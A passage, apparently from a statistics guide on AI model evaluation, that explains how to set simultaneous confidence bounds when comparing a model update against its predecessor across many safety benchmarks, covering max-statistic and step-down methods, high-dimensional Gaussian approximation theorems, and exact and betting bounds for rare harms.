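The simplest case to work out is one where every pair of benchmarks has the same error correlation, ρ. Each standardised error is then √ρ·A + √(1 − ρ)·B, where A is a normal number that all the benchmarks share and B is a separate one for each benchmark. For a given value a of the shared part, the 40 errors are independent, so the chance that all of them are at most c is a single probability raised to the 40th power. Averaging over the shared part gives

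P(M ≤ c) = ∫ φ(a) · Φ( (c − √ρ·a) / √(1 − ρ) )⁴⁰ da,

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the normal distribution function. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for c numerically gives the middle rows of the table. The last column shows how many of the 40 upper bounds would fall below the 3-point margin, on average, if the candidate were no different from the incumbent.

| Rule or error correlation | Critical value | Distance from estimate to bound | Bounds below the 3-point margin |
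|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.02 | 4.3 points | 7 |
| Max-statistic, ρ = 0 | 3.02 | 4.3 points | 7 |
| Max-statistic, ρ = 0.2 | 2.98 | 4.2 points | 8 |
| Max-statistic, ρ = 0.5 | 2.83 | 4.0 points | 10 |
| Max-statistic, ρ = 0.9 | 2.26 | 3.2 points | 18 |
| Pointwise (also ρ = 1) | 1.645 | 2.3 points | 27 |

The max-statistic's advantage over Bonferroni comes almost entirely from correlation. Without correlation, its critical value is Šidák's 3.016 instead of Bonferroni's 3.023, which changes the bound by only 0.01 percentage points. Moderate correlation helps only a little. At a correlation of 0.5, the critical value has moved 14% of the way from Bonferroni's to the pointwise one, and at 0.9 it has moved 55% of the way.

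A max-statistic needs about 437 items per benchmark at a correlation of 0.5, or about 280 at 0.9, to match the width of Bonferroni's bounds with 500 items. Using it takes only a few lines of code, and the reduction is useful, but it won't make up for an evaluation that has far too few items.

The critical value depends on the correlation between estimation errors, which arise from the random draw of each benchmark's items, not on the correlation between the true changes. An update might make a model worse on all 40 benchmarks for one common reason, but if each benchmark has its own independently drawn items, the errors are still independent and the critical value stays at 3.016. Errors correlate when benchmarks share something random, such as items or an evaluator.

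Real benchmarks are more likely to correlate in clusters than all equally. Suppose the 40 results come from eight sets of prompts, with each response scored on five criteria. If the five errors within each set were identical, there would be only eight independent errors, so the critical value would be 2.49 and the distance to the bound would be 3.5 points. In practice the errors within a set would match less closely, so the critical value would be between 2.49 and 3.016.

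The max-statistic also removes a penalty for reporting more results. If the developer adds a second, nearly identical scoring rule to each of the 40 benchmarks, Bonferroni divides the 5% by 80 and raises the critical value to 3.227, which widens every bound by 0.3 points. The max-statistic's critical value hardly changes, because near-copies of numbers already in a list barely affect the list's maximum. Bonferroni therefore gives developers a bad incentive to leave such results out of a safety evaluation.

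The max-statistic's critical value is never larger than Bonferroni's, although a simulated value can land slightly above it by chance. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out, for a closely related problem, that the quantile of a normal maximum never exceeds the Bonferroni value, because Bonferroni adds up the separate error probabilities as if they never overlapped. The developer gives up some robustness, since Bonferroni only needs each bound to be accurate by itself, while the max-statistic also needs the normal approximation to describe all the errors jointly.

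### Stepping down

For naming individual benchmarks as safe, Romano and Wolf describe a refinement, the step-down method, that allows more such claims at the same familywise error rate. It works as follows:

1. Compute the critical value for all 40 benchmarks and name as safe every benchmark whose upper bound is below the margin.
2. Set those benchmarks aside and compute a new critical value from the maximum over the remaining ones.
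3. Name any further benchmarks whose new upper bound is below the margin, and repeat until a round adds none.

The critical value falls from round to round because a maximum over fewer benchmarks tends to be smaller. Holm's method (1979) relaxes Bonferroni's thresholds in the same way, allowing each benchmark an error rate of 5%/40 at first, then 5%/39, and so on. Unlike the max-statistic version, which uses the correlation between benchmarks at every round, Holm's method does not account for it.

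The risk of wrongly naming any benchmark as safe stays at or below 5% across all rounds. To see why, call a benchmark bad if its true worsening is at or beyond the margin, and consider the first round in which the method names a bad benchmark as safe. All the bad benchmarks are still in the comparison at the start of that round, so the critical value is at least as large as the one for the bad benchmarks alone. The mistake can therefore happen only if the error on at least one bad benchmark exceeds the critical value for the bad benchmarks alone, and the chance of this is at most 5%.

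The argument holds only if the critical value never rises when benchmarks drop out. Reusing the same simulated draws in every round saves computing time and guarantees this, because removing numbers from a list can't increase its maximum. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that step-down with the multiplier bootstrap keeps the familywise error rate close to 5% in large samples, even when there are more benchmarks than items.

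The method helps more when more claims succeed in the first round. Consider the larger evaluation from before, with 2,190 items per benchmark, a standard error of 0.68 points and an error correlation of 0.5. If the candidate is no different from the incumbent, about 38 of the 40 benchmarks can be declared safe in the first round. For the remaining two, the critical value then drops from 2.83 to 1.92, and the distance from the estimate to its upper bound drops from 1.9 points to 1.3. A benchmark with an estimated worsening of 1.5 points has an upper bound of 3.4 in the first round and 2.8 in the second, which is low enough to declare it safe.

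The method also works for alarms, where the claim is that a benchmark got worse, but it usually helps little there. If the first round finds one regression among 40 benchmarks, the critical value for the other 39 falls by less than 0.01.

The smaller critical values don't carry over to ordinary confidence bounds. Suppose the method has classified 39 benchmarks as safe, and the last one has an estimated worsening of 2.2 points. With only that benchmark left, the critical value is 1.645 and the upper bound is 3.3 points. The developer can state with 95% confidence that the worsening is at most 3.3 points on this benchmark and at most 3 points on each of the other 39. It can't also state that the worsening on one of those 39 is at most 0.4 points, even if that benchmark's estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is 0.4.

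This is because step-down applies its 5% error rate only to claims about the margin. If a benchmark is truly 1 point worse, the claim that it is within 3 points is true, so the method doesn't need to guard against an error there. But a published upper bound of 0.4 points on the same benchmark's decline would be false. To guard against errors in any published bound, the developer has to use the larger critical value from the maximum over all 40 benchmarks. Step-down is therefore better for listing the benchmarks that meet a fixed margin, and the single critical value is better for a table that readers will compare with their own margins.

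## Why does the Gaussian approximation work for many metrics?

The critical values so far come from simulated normal numbers, but a paired difference on a pass/fail benchmark can only be −1, 0 or 1. For one benchmark, the central limit theorem justifies the normal approximation, because the average of many independent items is approximately normal whatever the distribution of a single item. The max-statistic is the largest of 40 errors, so it needs a stronger result that covers all 40 jointly.

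### The theorem

Chernozhukov and colleagues proved such a result in the paper that also established the multiplier bootstrap. They posted it in 2012 and revised it in 2013, and later papers cite the 2013 date.

In this section n is the number of items and p is the number of benchmarks, as in most of the literature, so p no longer stands for the flip rate. For item i on benchmark j, take the true mean difference minus the item's paired difference, and divide by the standard deviation of a single difference. Call the result x_ij. It has mean 0 and variance 1, and the largest standardised error is

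T = max over j of (x_1j + x_2j + … + x_nj) / √n.

Let Z be the largest coordinate of a normal vector with the same correlations. The theorem limits the gap between the two distributions:

|P(T ≤ t) − P(Z ≤ t)| ≤ C · n^(−c) for every t,

where C and c are positive constants that don't depend on n. If the developer uses the 95% quantile of Z as the critical value, the true coverage differs from 95% by at most the right-hand side.

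For a fixed number of benchmarks, the ordinary central limit theorem implies that the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. The 2013 theorem also covers cases where the number of benchmarks, p, grows with n and far exceeds it. For scores within a fixed range, the gap still shrinks to zero if (log p)⁷/n does so at a polynomial rate (log is the natural logarithm throughout). The theorem allows any correlations between benchmarks.

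### Why the number of benchmarks matters so little

The proof has three steps and avoids adding up the approximation errors of the separate benchmarks. Adding them up would give an error bound 250 times as large for 10,000 benchmarks as for 40.

The first step replaces the maximum by a smooth function, because the maximum has a kink wherever two benchmarks tie and calculus doesn't work there. The replacement is

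F(z) = (1/β) · log( e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βz_p) ).

The smooth maximum of p errors is never below the true maximum and never more than log(p)/β above it. For the three standardised errors used earlier, −1.06, 0.42 and 0.71, the smooth maximum with β = 10 is 0.715, compared with a true maximum of 0.71. The gap is largest when all the benchmarks tie, and with 40 benchmarks and β = 10 it is then 0.37.

The smooth maximum F is also the reason the number of benchmarks, p, enters only through its logarithm. If the error on benchmark j rises slightly, F rises by that amount times a weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so adding benchmarks divides the same total among more terms. The absolute values of F's second derivatives sum to at most 2β, and those of its third derivatives to at most 6β², however many benchmarks there are.

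In the second step, the proof exchanges the data for normal numbers gradually. It follows the mixture √t · (data) + √(1−t) · (normal vector) as t goes from 1 to 0. The data and the normal vector have the same covariances, so the mixture has them too at every t. A Taylor expansion then shows how much the smooth maximum's distribution can change along the way. The first-order terms vanish because everything has mean zero, and the second-order terms cancel because the covariances match. In the third-order terms, each row contributes a factor of (1/√n)³, and there are n rows, which leaves 1/√n. (The full proof also truncates very large observations, which adds smaller terms.)

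The third step returns from the smooth maximum to the true one. Smoothing can change whether the largest error is below t only if that error is close to t. This step therefore relies on anti-concentration, which means that the maximum of a normal vector is unlikely to fall in any given narrow band. With 40 independent benchmarks, the density of the maximum never exceeds about 0.88, so a band 0.1 standard errors wide contains the maximum less than 9% of the time. With 10,000 benchmarks, the peak density is still only about 1.46. Near the 95% critical value, the density is much lower, about 0.16 for 40 benchmarks, so moving the critical value by 0.1 standard errors changes the coverage by about 1.6 percentage points.

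A larger β reduces the error from smoothing but increases the error from the exchange. Ignoring logarithms, the smoothing error is about 1/β. The exchange error is about β³/√n, because the proof also has to smooth the yes-or-no question, and a sharper step has larger derivatives. The two errors are equal at β = n^(1/8), so the total error shrinks very slowly, at a rate of about n^(−1/8). With 500 items, β would be only 2.2, and the smooth maximum could exceed the true maximum by 1.7 standard errors.

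### Three conditions

The Gaussian approximation requires the rows to be independent, so one item's scores must not carry information about another item's errors. Related items, such as rewordings of one request, therefore count together as one row. Benchmarks may depend on each other in any way.

The tails have to be light, so that no single row can dominate a sum. Pass/fail differences never exceed 1, but standardising them magnifies the rare ones. With no true change and a flip rate of 10%, a flip has a standardised size of 1/√0.10, or 3.2. At a flip rate of 1% it is 10. Dividing by √n gives the largest contribution that one item can make to the standardised error:

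1 / √(n × flip rate) = 1 / √(expected number of flips).

In the running example this is 1/√50, or 0.14 standard errors. The quality of the approximation on a pass/fail benchmark therefore depends more on the number of flips than on the number of items. Unbounded scores, such as the number of steps an agent takes, can have much heavier tails.

The variances also have to stay away from zero, for a reason Gao and Zhang (2026) explain in *Cubic-Root Gaussian Approximation under Unrestricted Covariance*. Multiplying a benchmark's scores by a tiny number shrinks its largest observation, which would lower the error bound without making the distribution any closer to normal. Dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation removes this problem unless the standard deviation is zero, as it would be if no item's result could change.

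Vijaykumar (2026), in *A Scale-Free Density Bound for Gaussian Maxima*, weakens the variance condition for maxima of unstandardised errors. Only one benchmark needs a variance bounded away from zero if the permitted error rate is below one third, which includes the usual 5%. This is because a benchmark with almost no variance rarely produces the largest error, so it hardly affects the upper quantiles. The weaker condition would help a developer that gives every bound the same width in percentage points, but not one that standardises the errors.

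Standardising adds its own error because the developer has to estimate the standard deviations. With about 50 flips per benchmark, the estimated standard error is typically off by about 7%, which shifts a three-standard-error bound by about 0.2 standard errors. Chernozhukov and colleagues allow for statistics that differ slightly from an exact maximum of averages, provided the difference shrinks quickly enough as n grows.

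### What counts as a row when benchmarks have separate items

If evaluators score the same 500 responses on 40 criteria, each row of data is one item with 40 paired differences. In most collections of benchmarks, however, each item has a score on only one test. A fraud test and a health test, for example, have no items in common.

The 2013 theorem still applies if each of the 20,000 items is a row with one entry that can differ from zero. The rows are independent but don't all have the same distribution, since a fraud item always has a zero in the health column, and the theorem allows this. The larger number of rows doesn't improve the approximation, because each benchmark's sum still contains 500 items and about 50 flips, so one item can contribute 0.14 standard errors. A single small benchmark can spoil the guarantee for the whole set, because the worst-case bound uses the largest such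 contribution on any benchmark. With 50 items and 5 expected flips, one flip contributes 0.45 standard errors.

The high-dimensional theorem is also largely unnecessary when the benchmarks have separate items, because their 40 errors are then independent. The Šidák calculation applies, and the developer only needs each benchmark's own error to be close to normal. The theorem becomes important when benchmarks share items.

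### From the theorem to the bootstrap

The theorem compares the data with a normal vector that has the true correlations, which the developer doesn't know. The multiplier bootstrap instead simulates a normal vector with the sample's correlations. The only remaining step is to bound how much the distribution of a normal vector's maximum changes when its covariances change slightly.

Chernozhukov and colleagues answer this with a comparison of two normal vectors. If no entry of the two covariance matrices differs by more than Δ, the distributions of the maxima differ by at most a constant times

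Δ^(1/3) · (log(p/Δ))^(2/3).

When tails are light, the largest of the roughly p²/2 sampling errors in the estimated covariances, Δ, grows only with the square root of log p, so it can shrink to zero even when p is much larger than n. The bootstrap's error is the sum of two gaps: the gap between the data and a normal vector with the true covariances, and the gap between that vector and a normal vector with the estimated covariances.

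Suppose 40 benchmarks share 500 items and their flips are independent. The sample correlation is off by about 0.045 for a typical pair of benchmarks, and may be off by 0.15 or more for the worst of the 780 pairs. These errors have little effect on the critical value because they go in both directions. Even raising all 780 correlations from 0 to 0.2 would only lower it from 3.02 to 2.98.

Normal multipliers have a symmetric distribution, so the simulated errors are symmetric even if the real ones are skewed. Feng (2026), in *High Dimensional Bootstrap and Asymptotic Expansion for the k-th Largest Coordinate*, shows that multipliers whose third moment is 1 remove the leading part of the resulting coverage error and reduce the total to about 1/n. The proof assumes that benchmarks are weakly correlated and that scores have a partly continuous distribution, which rules out pass/fail items. However,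 a pass/fail benchmark with no true change has no skewness to reproduce, because flips in the two directions are equally likely.

### From n^(−1/8) to n^(−1/2)

Halving the approximation error takes 256 times as many items if the error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/8), but only four times as many at n^(−1/2), the usual rate for a single average. For over a decade, researchers didn't know whether the approximation for the maximum across metrics could reach the faster rate without restrictions on the correlations between them.

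Progress for general correlations came in stages. By Gao and Zhang's account, results published in 2017 and 2021 reached n^(−1/6), and one from 2022 reached n^(−1/4), which its authors' group then conjectured to be close to the best possible. Gao and Zhang disproved the conjecture in September 2026 with a rate of n^(−1/3). In November, Lopes and Masini (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation*, reached n^(−1/2) for rows that are independent, identically distributed and sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a suitable spread. Three days later came Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp High-Dimensional Gaussian Approximations over Rectangles without Covariance Restrictions*, with the same rate, a smaller dependence on p, and no need for identically distributed rows. (ChatGPT 5.6 Pro produced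 the first version of Gao and Zhang's proof, and Chernozhukov and colleagues developed theirs with another OpenAI model.)

The gains came from reducing the error introduced by replacing data with normal numbers. Gao and Zhang first construct an intermediate vector by keeping each row with probability 1/8 and doubling the ones they keep. This halves the variance, since 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, and an independent normal vector supplies the other half. The third moment stays the same, since 8 × 1/8 = 1. The third-order terms that contributed β³/√n to the error in 2013 therefore cancel between the data and the intermediate vector. The proof also uses the normal part already present when it replaces the remaining data. The remaining error is about β²/n, ignoring logarithms, and setting this equal to the smoothing error of 1/β gives a rate of n^(−1/3).

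The November paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues reduces this error term further, to about β/n, which gives a rate of n^(−1/2). It uses the fact that a smoothed yes-or-no function changes appreciably only near its boundary, where the largest estimation error rarely falls.

Earlier papers had reached the n^(−1/2) rate by assuming more. Most of them needed the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix to stay above zero. This eigenvalue is zero when one benchmark's error is an exact linear combination of the others, as when a developer reports eight criteria together with their average. It is close to zero when the combination is almost exact. *Central Limit Theorem and Bootstrap Approximation in High Dimensions*, by Lopes (2020), assumed a positive smallest eigenvalue in its main theorem and extended the result to matrices close to one that meets this condition. *Nearly optimal central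 limit theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions* (2020) has a bound that grows as the eigenvalue shrinks. Other papers assumed a log-concave density, a smooth single-peaked shape that pass/fail scores can't have, or a condition on the correlations within every group of three benchmarks.

The eigenvalue assumption causes the most trouble when benchmarks are highly correlated, which is also when the max-statistic is most useful. In *Optimal central limit theorem for bounded random variables in high dimensions*, Aronow and Lopatto (2026) prove a bound for scores within a fixed range that removes a factor of log n from the previous best. The bound still divides by the smallest eigenvalue, which is 1 − ρ when every pair of benchmarks has correlation ρ. In the running example, leaving out an unknown constant, their expression is 1.4 for uncorrelated benchmarks and 14 at a correlation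 of 0.9. The expression in the November paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues instead falls from 2.4 to about 1.4, because it includes the expected size of the largest normal error, which shrinks as the benchmarks become more correlated.

*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) applies the 2017 theorem to rankings of language models from pairwise comparisons because the theorem holds even when the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is zero.

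Lopes and Masini also improve the bootstrap part of the argument. They measure the relative error in the estimated variance of each benchmark and of the sum and difference of each pair. The bootstrap error is nearly proportional to this variance error, instead of to its cube root as in 2013, and it doesn't grow when two benchmarks are almost identical. A variance error of 0.001 has a cube root of 0.1, so the improvement is large when samples are big. The bootstrap error therefore also shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/2).

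Heavy tails limit all of these rates. The November paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues shows that n^(−1/4) is the best possible rate if the largest score in a row has only a bounded fourth moment. A developer that compares the cost or duration of agent runs may face this limit. It could cap extreme values before averaging, but this also changes the estimand.

### What the theorems guarantee for 40 benchmarks

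None of these results guarantees that the bounds in the running example are valid. With p = 40 benchmarks and n = 500 items, (log p)⁷/n is about 19, but the 2013 theorem requires it to be close to zero. The table's values are calculated by setting the unknown constant and the tail-size factor in each published expression to 1. Each expression limits the error in a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so a value of 1 or more is uninformative.

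| Result for general correlations | Rate, ignoring logarithms | Rows identically distributed? | Value for 40 benchmarks of 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2013 | n^(−1/8) | Not required | 3.4 |
| The 2022 result | n^(−1/4) | Not required | 4.0 |
| Gao and Zhang, September 2026 | n^(−1/3) | Not required | 47 |
| Lopes and Masini, November 2026 | n^(−1/2) | Required | 270 |
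| Chernozhukov and colleagues, November 2026 | n^(−1/2) | Not required | 0.9 |

An expression with a faster rate can still be larger at realistic sample sizes because of its logarithms. Lopes and Masini's expression is log³(pn) · log(n)/√n. With 500 items, the logarithms multiply to about 6,000, while √n is about 22. With all constants set to 1, this expression stays above the 2013 one until each benchmark has nearly three trillion items. The result matters because it establishes what is possible as n grows.

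The 0.9 in the last row of the table would apply only if every item flipped. At the running example's flip rate of 10%, the value is 2.4. If the unknown constant were 1, reducing this value to one percentage point would take about 100 million items per benchmark.

This bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct data for which the error is as large as their bound, apart from a constant and one logarithmic factor. Some of their examples have many independent, skewed coordinates whose small tail errors add up in the maximum. Others add a rare component that produces large values. The error could be far smaller in an evaluation whose data look nothing like these examples.

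Even for a single benchmark, worst-case guarantees can be much too loose for these bounds. The classical guarantee for one average is the Berry–Esseen theorem, whose constant is known to be below 0.48. With 50 expected flips, it guarantees only that the normal approximation is off by no more than about 7 percentage points. Each of the 40 simultaneous bounds is allowed to fail only 0.13% of the time, so an error that large would be far greater than the allowed failure rate.

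The theorems show that the method's error vanishes as the evaluations grow, but they don't establish whether 500 items are enough. A developer can investigate that by simulating data like its own. In simulations from 2013, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that the Gaussian approximation was close to the actual distribution, especially in the tails that determine critical values, even though their example had much heavier tails than pass/fail scores have.

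Forty comparisons is also a modest number, and the high-dimensional theory becomes more useful when a developer splits its benchmarks by language, topic and type of user and checks thousands of slices. If the number of flips per comparison stays the same, going from 40 independent comparisons to 10,000 multiplies the main term of the November bound by only about 3.6. About 13 times as many flips per comparison would offset that increase.

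In practice the number of flips per slice would fall. A slice with 1% of a 20,000-item evaluation would have only 20 flips at a 10% flip rate. Slices also overlap, and developers usually report them next to the overall score, which is an exact weighted average of any set of non-overlapping slices that covers the benchmark. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero, so the earlier n^(−1/2) theorems would not apply, but the November theorem by Chernozhukov and colleagues would.

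## Do the bounds hold for small benchmarks and rare harms?

In the running example, 500 items are enough for the bound to hold if the true change is zero. Suppose 50 items flip, and each flip is equally likely to be a worsening or an improvement. With the Bonferroni critical value of 3.023, the upper bound falls below zero only if at least 36 of the 50 flips are improvements. The chance of that is 0.13%, close to the 0.125% allowed under the Bonferroni correction.

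Rare harms are different because nearly all the flips go one way. If the incumbent never gives usable instructions for a weapon, every flip is a new failure. Suppose the candidate gives such instructions on 3% of requests. It would fail on 15 of 500 items on average. If it happened to fail on only seven, the estimated worsening would be 1.4 points with a standard error of 0.53 points, and the Bonferroni upper bound would be 2.99 points, just below the true 3. Seven or fewer failures occur 1.7% of the time, so the bound falls below the true worsening about 13 times as often as permitted.

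| Candidate's true failure rate (incumbent never fails) | Expected failures in 500 items | Pointwise bound too low (target 5%) | Bonferroni bound too low (target 0.125%) | All 40 bounds hold, if independent (target 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 51% |
| 1% | 5 | 12.3% | 4.0% | 20% |
| 0.4% | 2 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The bounds fail because the estimate and its standard error shrink together. When a sample has unusually few failures by chance, the estimate is too low and the data also look less variable, so the margin for error is too small to cover the gap. Simultaneous bounds are affected more than pointwise ones because they depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal curve fits worst.

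### When neither version fails

Every miss in the last row of the table comes from an evaluation with no failures. All 500 paired differences are then zero, so the standard error and the upper bound are both zero, whatever the critical value. The pointwise and Bonferroni columns therefore show the same 13.5%.

The bootstrap has the same problem. Resampling 500 zeros gives 500 zeros, and the multiplier bootstrap divides zero by zero. Software that skips such a benchmark will report a worsening of at most zero, which wrongly implies that the developer has proved the candidate harmless. A single flipped item helps only a little, because 37% of ordinary bootstrap samples would leave it out.

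Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the interval has the same collapse to zero width when a single model gets every question right or every question wrong. They also simulated evaluations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, normal intervals with nominal 95% coverage contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This modest shortfall is an average over all accuracies, most of them far from the extremes where rare harms lie.

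An exact calculation avoids the problem. If the candidate's failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

With 40 simultaneous Bonferroni bounds, the error probability allowed for each one falls from 0.05 to 0.00125, and the bound rises from 0.99% to 2.2%. The developer would need about 670 trials without a failure to bring it back to 0.99%, and about 6,700 to bring it down to 0.1%. The worsening can't exceed the share of items on which only the candidate fails, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on the worsening.

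The same idea works when there are some failures. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest failure rate that would still produce that few failures or fewer at least 5% of the time. One failure in 300 trials raises the pointwise bound to 1.6% and the Bonferroni bound to 3.0%. Bowyer and colleagues find that this method gives wider intervals than necessary on average, and they prefer either Wilson's approximate interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every failure rate as equally likely. With no failures in 300 trials, that Bayesian bound is 0.99%, the same as the pointwise Clopper-Pearson bound, so the choice between them matters little in the case that worries safety teams most.

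For alarms, the exact test uses only the flips. If the update didn't change the failure rate, the chance that all k flips are new failures is 1/2ᵏ. Five flips, all new failures, are therefore enough for a pointwise alarm at the 5% level, but a Bonferroni alarm across 40 benchmarks needs at least ten.

### Simulations with fewer than 100 items

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested several of these methods on small samples. The simulations covered pass/fail scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Each run compared 3, 5, 10 or 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, on the same items and computed an interval for every pair, which meant 190 intervals for 20 conditions.

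The four methods for simultaneous intervals were Bonferroni, Šidák, the joint bootstrap and a bootstrap version of the max-statistic. The joint bootstrap uses resampling to choose a common error rate for the separate intervals. For pass/fail scores, the table shows how often all the intervals in a run contained the true values, against a target of 95%.

| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst setting |
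|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Šidák | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 92.3% |
| Bonferroni | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 91.3% |
| Joint bootstrap | 93.6% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 48.3% |
| Bootstrap max-statistic | 78.0% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 95.3% | 3.3% |

The max-statistic did much better on the other kinds of data, where its lowest coverage in any setting was 91.7% for continuous scores and 89.7% for ratings. It has trouble only with pass/fail data, where a small sample can easily contain no flips. The joint bootstrap's coverage looks acceptable on average but fell sharply on sparse pass/fail data. Arawjo therefore recommends Šidák for simultaneous intervals with fewer than 100 items.

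Bootstrap intervals for single comparisons were also overconfident in nearly every case. On pass/fail data, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. The main exception was a smoothed bootstrap, which reached its target coverage on continuous scores and ratings.

The advantage of Šidák over Bonferroni is less clear than it appears in Arawjo's table. For ratings, the Bonferroni intervals were on average 9% wider than the Šidák intervals, but the choice of correction alone changes the width by less than 1%, so the underlying intervals probably differed in some other way. A developer that already uses Bonferroni has little reason to switch.

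Šidák's good results on pass/fail data also depend on the interval it widens. Arawjo used one by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary flip in each direction so that the standard error is never zero. In its worst setting, its coverage was 91.7%, against 89.0% for a Bayesian interval for paired data from Bowyer and colleagues. But it isn't exact. With no flips in 300 items, it gives an upper bound of 1.4 points as one of 40 Bonferroni bounds, while the exact calculation gives 2.2. If the candidate truly failed on 1.5% of items and the incumbent on none, the developer would see no flips 1.1% of the time. The 1.4-point bound would be wrong each time that happened, which is about nine times as often as permitted.

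For p-values, Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's step-down method only with at least 30 items. On real benchmark data, its familywise error rate was 7.8% with 10 items, above the 5% target, and 2.5% with 30. Even with more items, Arawjo advises against the method if any of the compared groups has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. A safety benchmark of 500 items with a 0.5% failure rate would usually have fewer than five failures, so this exception would apply.

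The recommended substitute is Shaffer's procedure, which gains power from logical links between pairwise comparisons. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The comparisons after a model update have no such links, because each benchmark compares the same two versions on a different behaviour, so Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm's.

One of Arawjo's examples shows that valid intervals can be too wide to be useful on a small sample. A small model sorted support tickets into categories using each of eight prompts, and the results on 120 tickets served as the truth. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of them and compared all 28 pairs of prompts. Even with a Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals was wrong in about 90% of draws. With Bonett and Price's intervals and the same correction, this happened in 0.6% of draws, but the intervals ruled out the worst prompt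 only 3% of the time. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out 97% of the time.

### Many items from one scenario

The calculations so far treat items as independent, which ten questions about one scenario are not. If each scenario has m items and the correlation between results within a scenario is ρ, the variance of the average grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 500 items in the running example came from 50 scenarios with ten items each, and the paired differences had a within-scenario correlation of 0.3. The design effect would be 3.7, which would raise the standard error from 1.41 to 2.72 points, as if the benchmark had 135 independent items.

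*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school maths problems from templates. When evaluations used 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

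Resampling whole scenarios instead of single items corrects for this only if there are enough scenarios. In Qiu's tests, resampling templates gave 97% coverage with 50 templates but 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, resampling projects gave 82% coverage with four projects and 53% with two. With one project it gave 0%, because every resample contained the same project, so the estimated variance was zero.

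Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results, and multiplies the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated evaluations. Those results are for single models' scores, and ρ varied between models, so a developer comparing two versions should estimate ρ from the paired differences in its own earlier updates. Adding variants of the same scenarios improves precision very little, since at the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found between variants of a template, going from five to ten per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

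If nothing failed, the data contain no information about ρ. The safe choice is to count each scenario as one trial. With no failures in 300 items from 30 scenarios, the exact upper bound is then 9.5%, compared with 0.99% if each item counts as a trial. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 bounds, the 9.5% rises to 20%. These bounds are very pessimistic if the items are nearly independent, but only more scenarios or evidence from elsewhere can justify lower ones.

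### Bounds that hold at any sample size

The exact binomial calculation needs pass/fail results, but a paired difference can also be −1. The bound for a paired difference is therefore an upper bound on the share of items that got worse minus a lower bound on the share that improved, each calculated with half the permitted error. With 30 items worse and 20 better out of 500, this gives 8.5% − 2.5% = 6.0 points, compared with 4.3 points for the Gaussian bound.

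Hoeffding's inequality needs only a known range, but its bounds are much wider. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains that the inequality in effect assumes the largest possible variance, which is 1/4 for scores between 0 and 1. Rare failures have a variance far below that. In the 32-slice simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the Hoeffding rule released the harmful candidate 0.3% of the time, against 2.6% for the exact rule. Both rules were designed only to keep this rate below 5%, so the Hoeffding rule's extra strictness mostly reduces power.

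Betting bounds also need only a known range, and they adapt to the variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed them as follows. To test whether the true worsening could be as large as δ, the developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that it is smaller. After each item with paired difference D, the money is multiplied by

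1 + b(δ − D),

where b is the stake, chosen before seeing that item. If the true worsening is δ or more, the developer can't expect to gain from any such bet, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units therefore rules out δ with 95% confidence. For one of 40 Bonferroni bounds, the target is 800 units. Each item's expected difference must stay the same whatever the earlier items showed, so related items break the guarantee here too.

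With no flips, the largest permitted stake multiplies the money by 1/(1 − δ) at every item. After 300 items the money reaches 20 units exactly when (1 − δ)³⁰⁰ is 5%, which gives the exact bound of 0.99%. However, a single new failure would have wiped out the money. Staking half as much avoids this but roughly doubles the bound. The next table shows the distance from estimate to bound for each method, with half stakes in the first case and the best fixed stake in the second.

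| Method | What it needs besides independent items | No flips in 300 items: alone / one of 40 | 30 worse, 20 better in 500 items: alone / one of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Enough flips, in both directions | 0 / 0 points | 2.3 / 4.3 points |
| Exact binomial | Pass/fail scores | 1.0 / 2.2 points | 4.0 / 6.5 points |
| Betting | Known range | 2.0 / 4.3 points | 3.6 / 5.5 points |
| Hoeffding | Known range | 14.1 / 21.1 points | 10.9 / 16.4 points |

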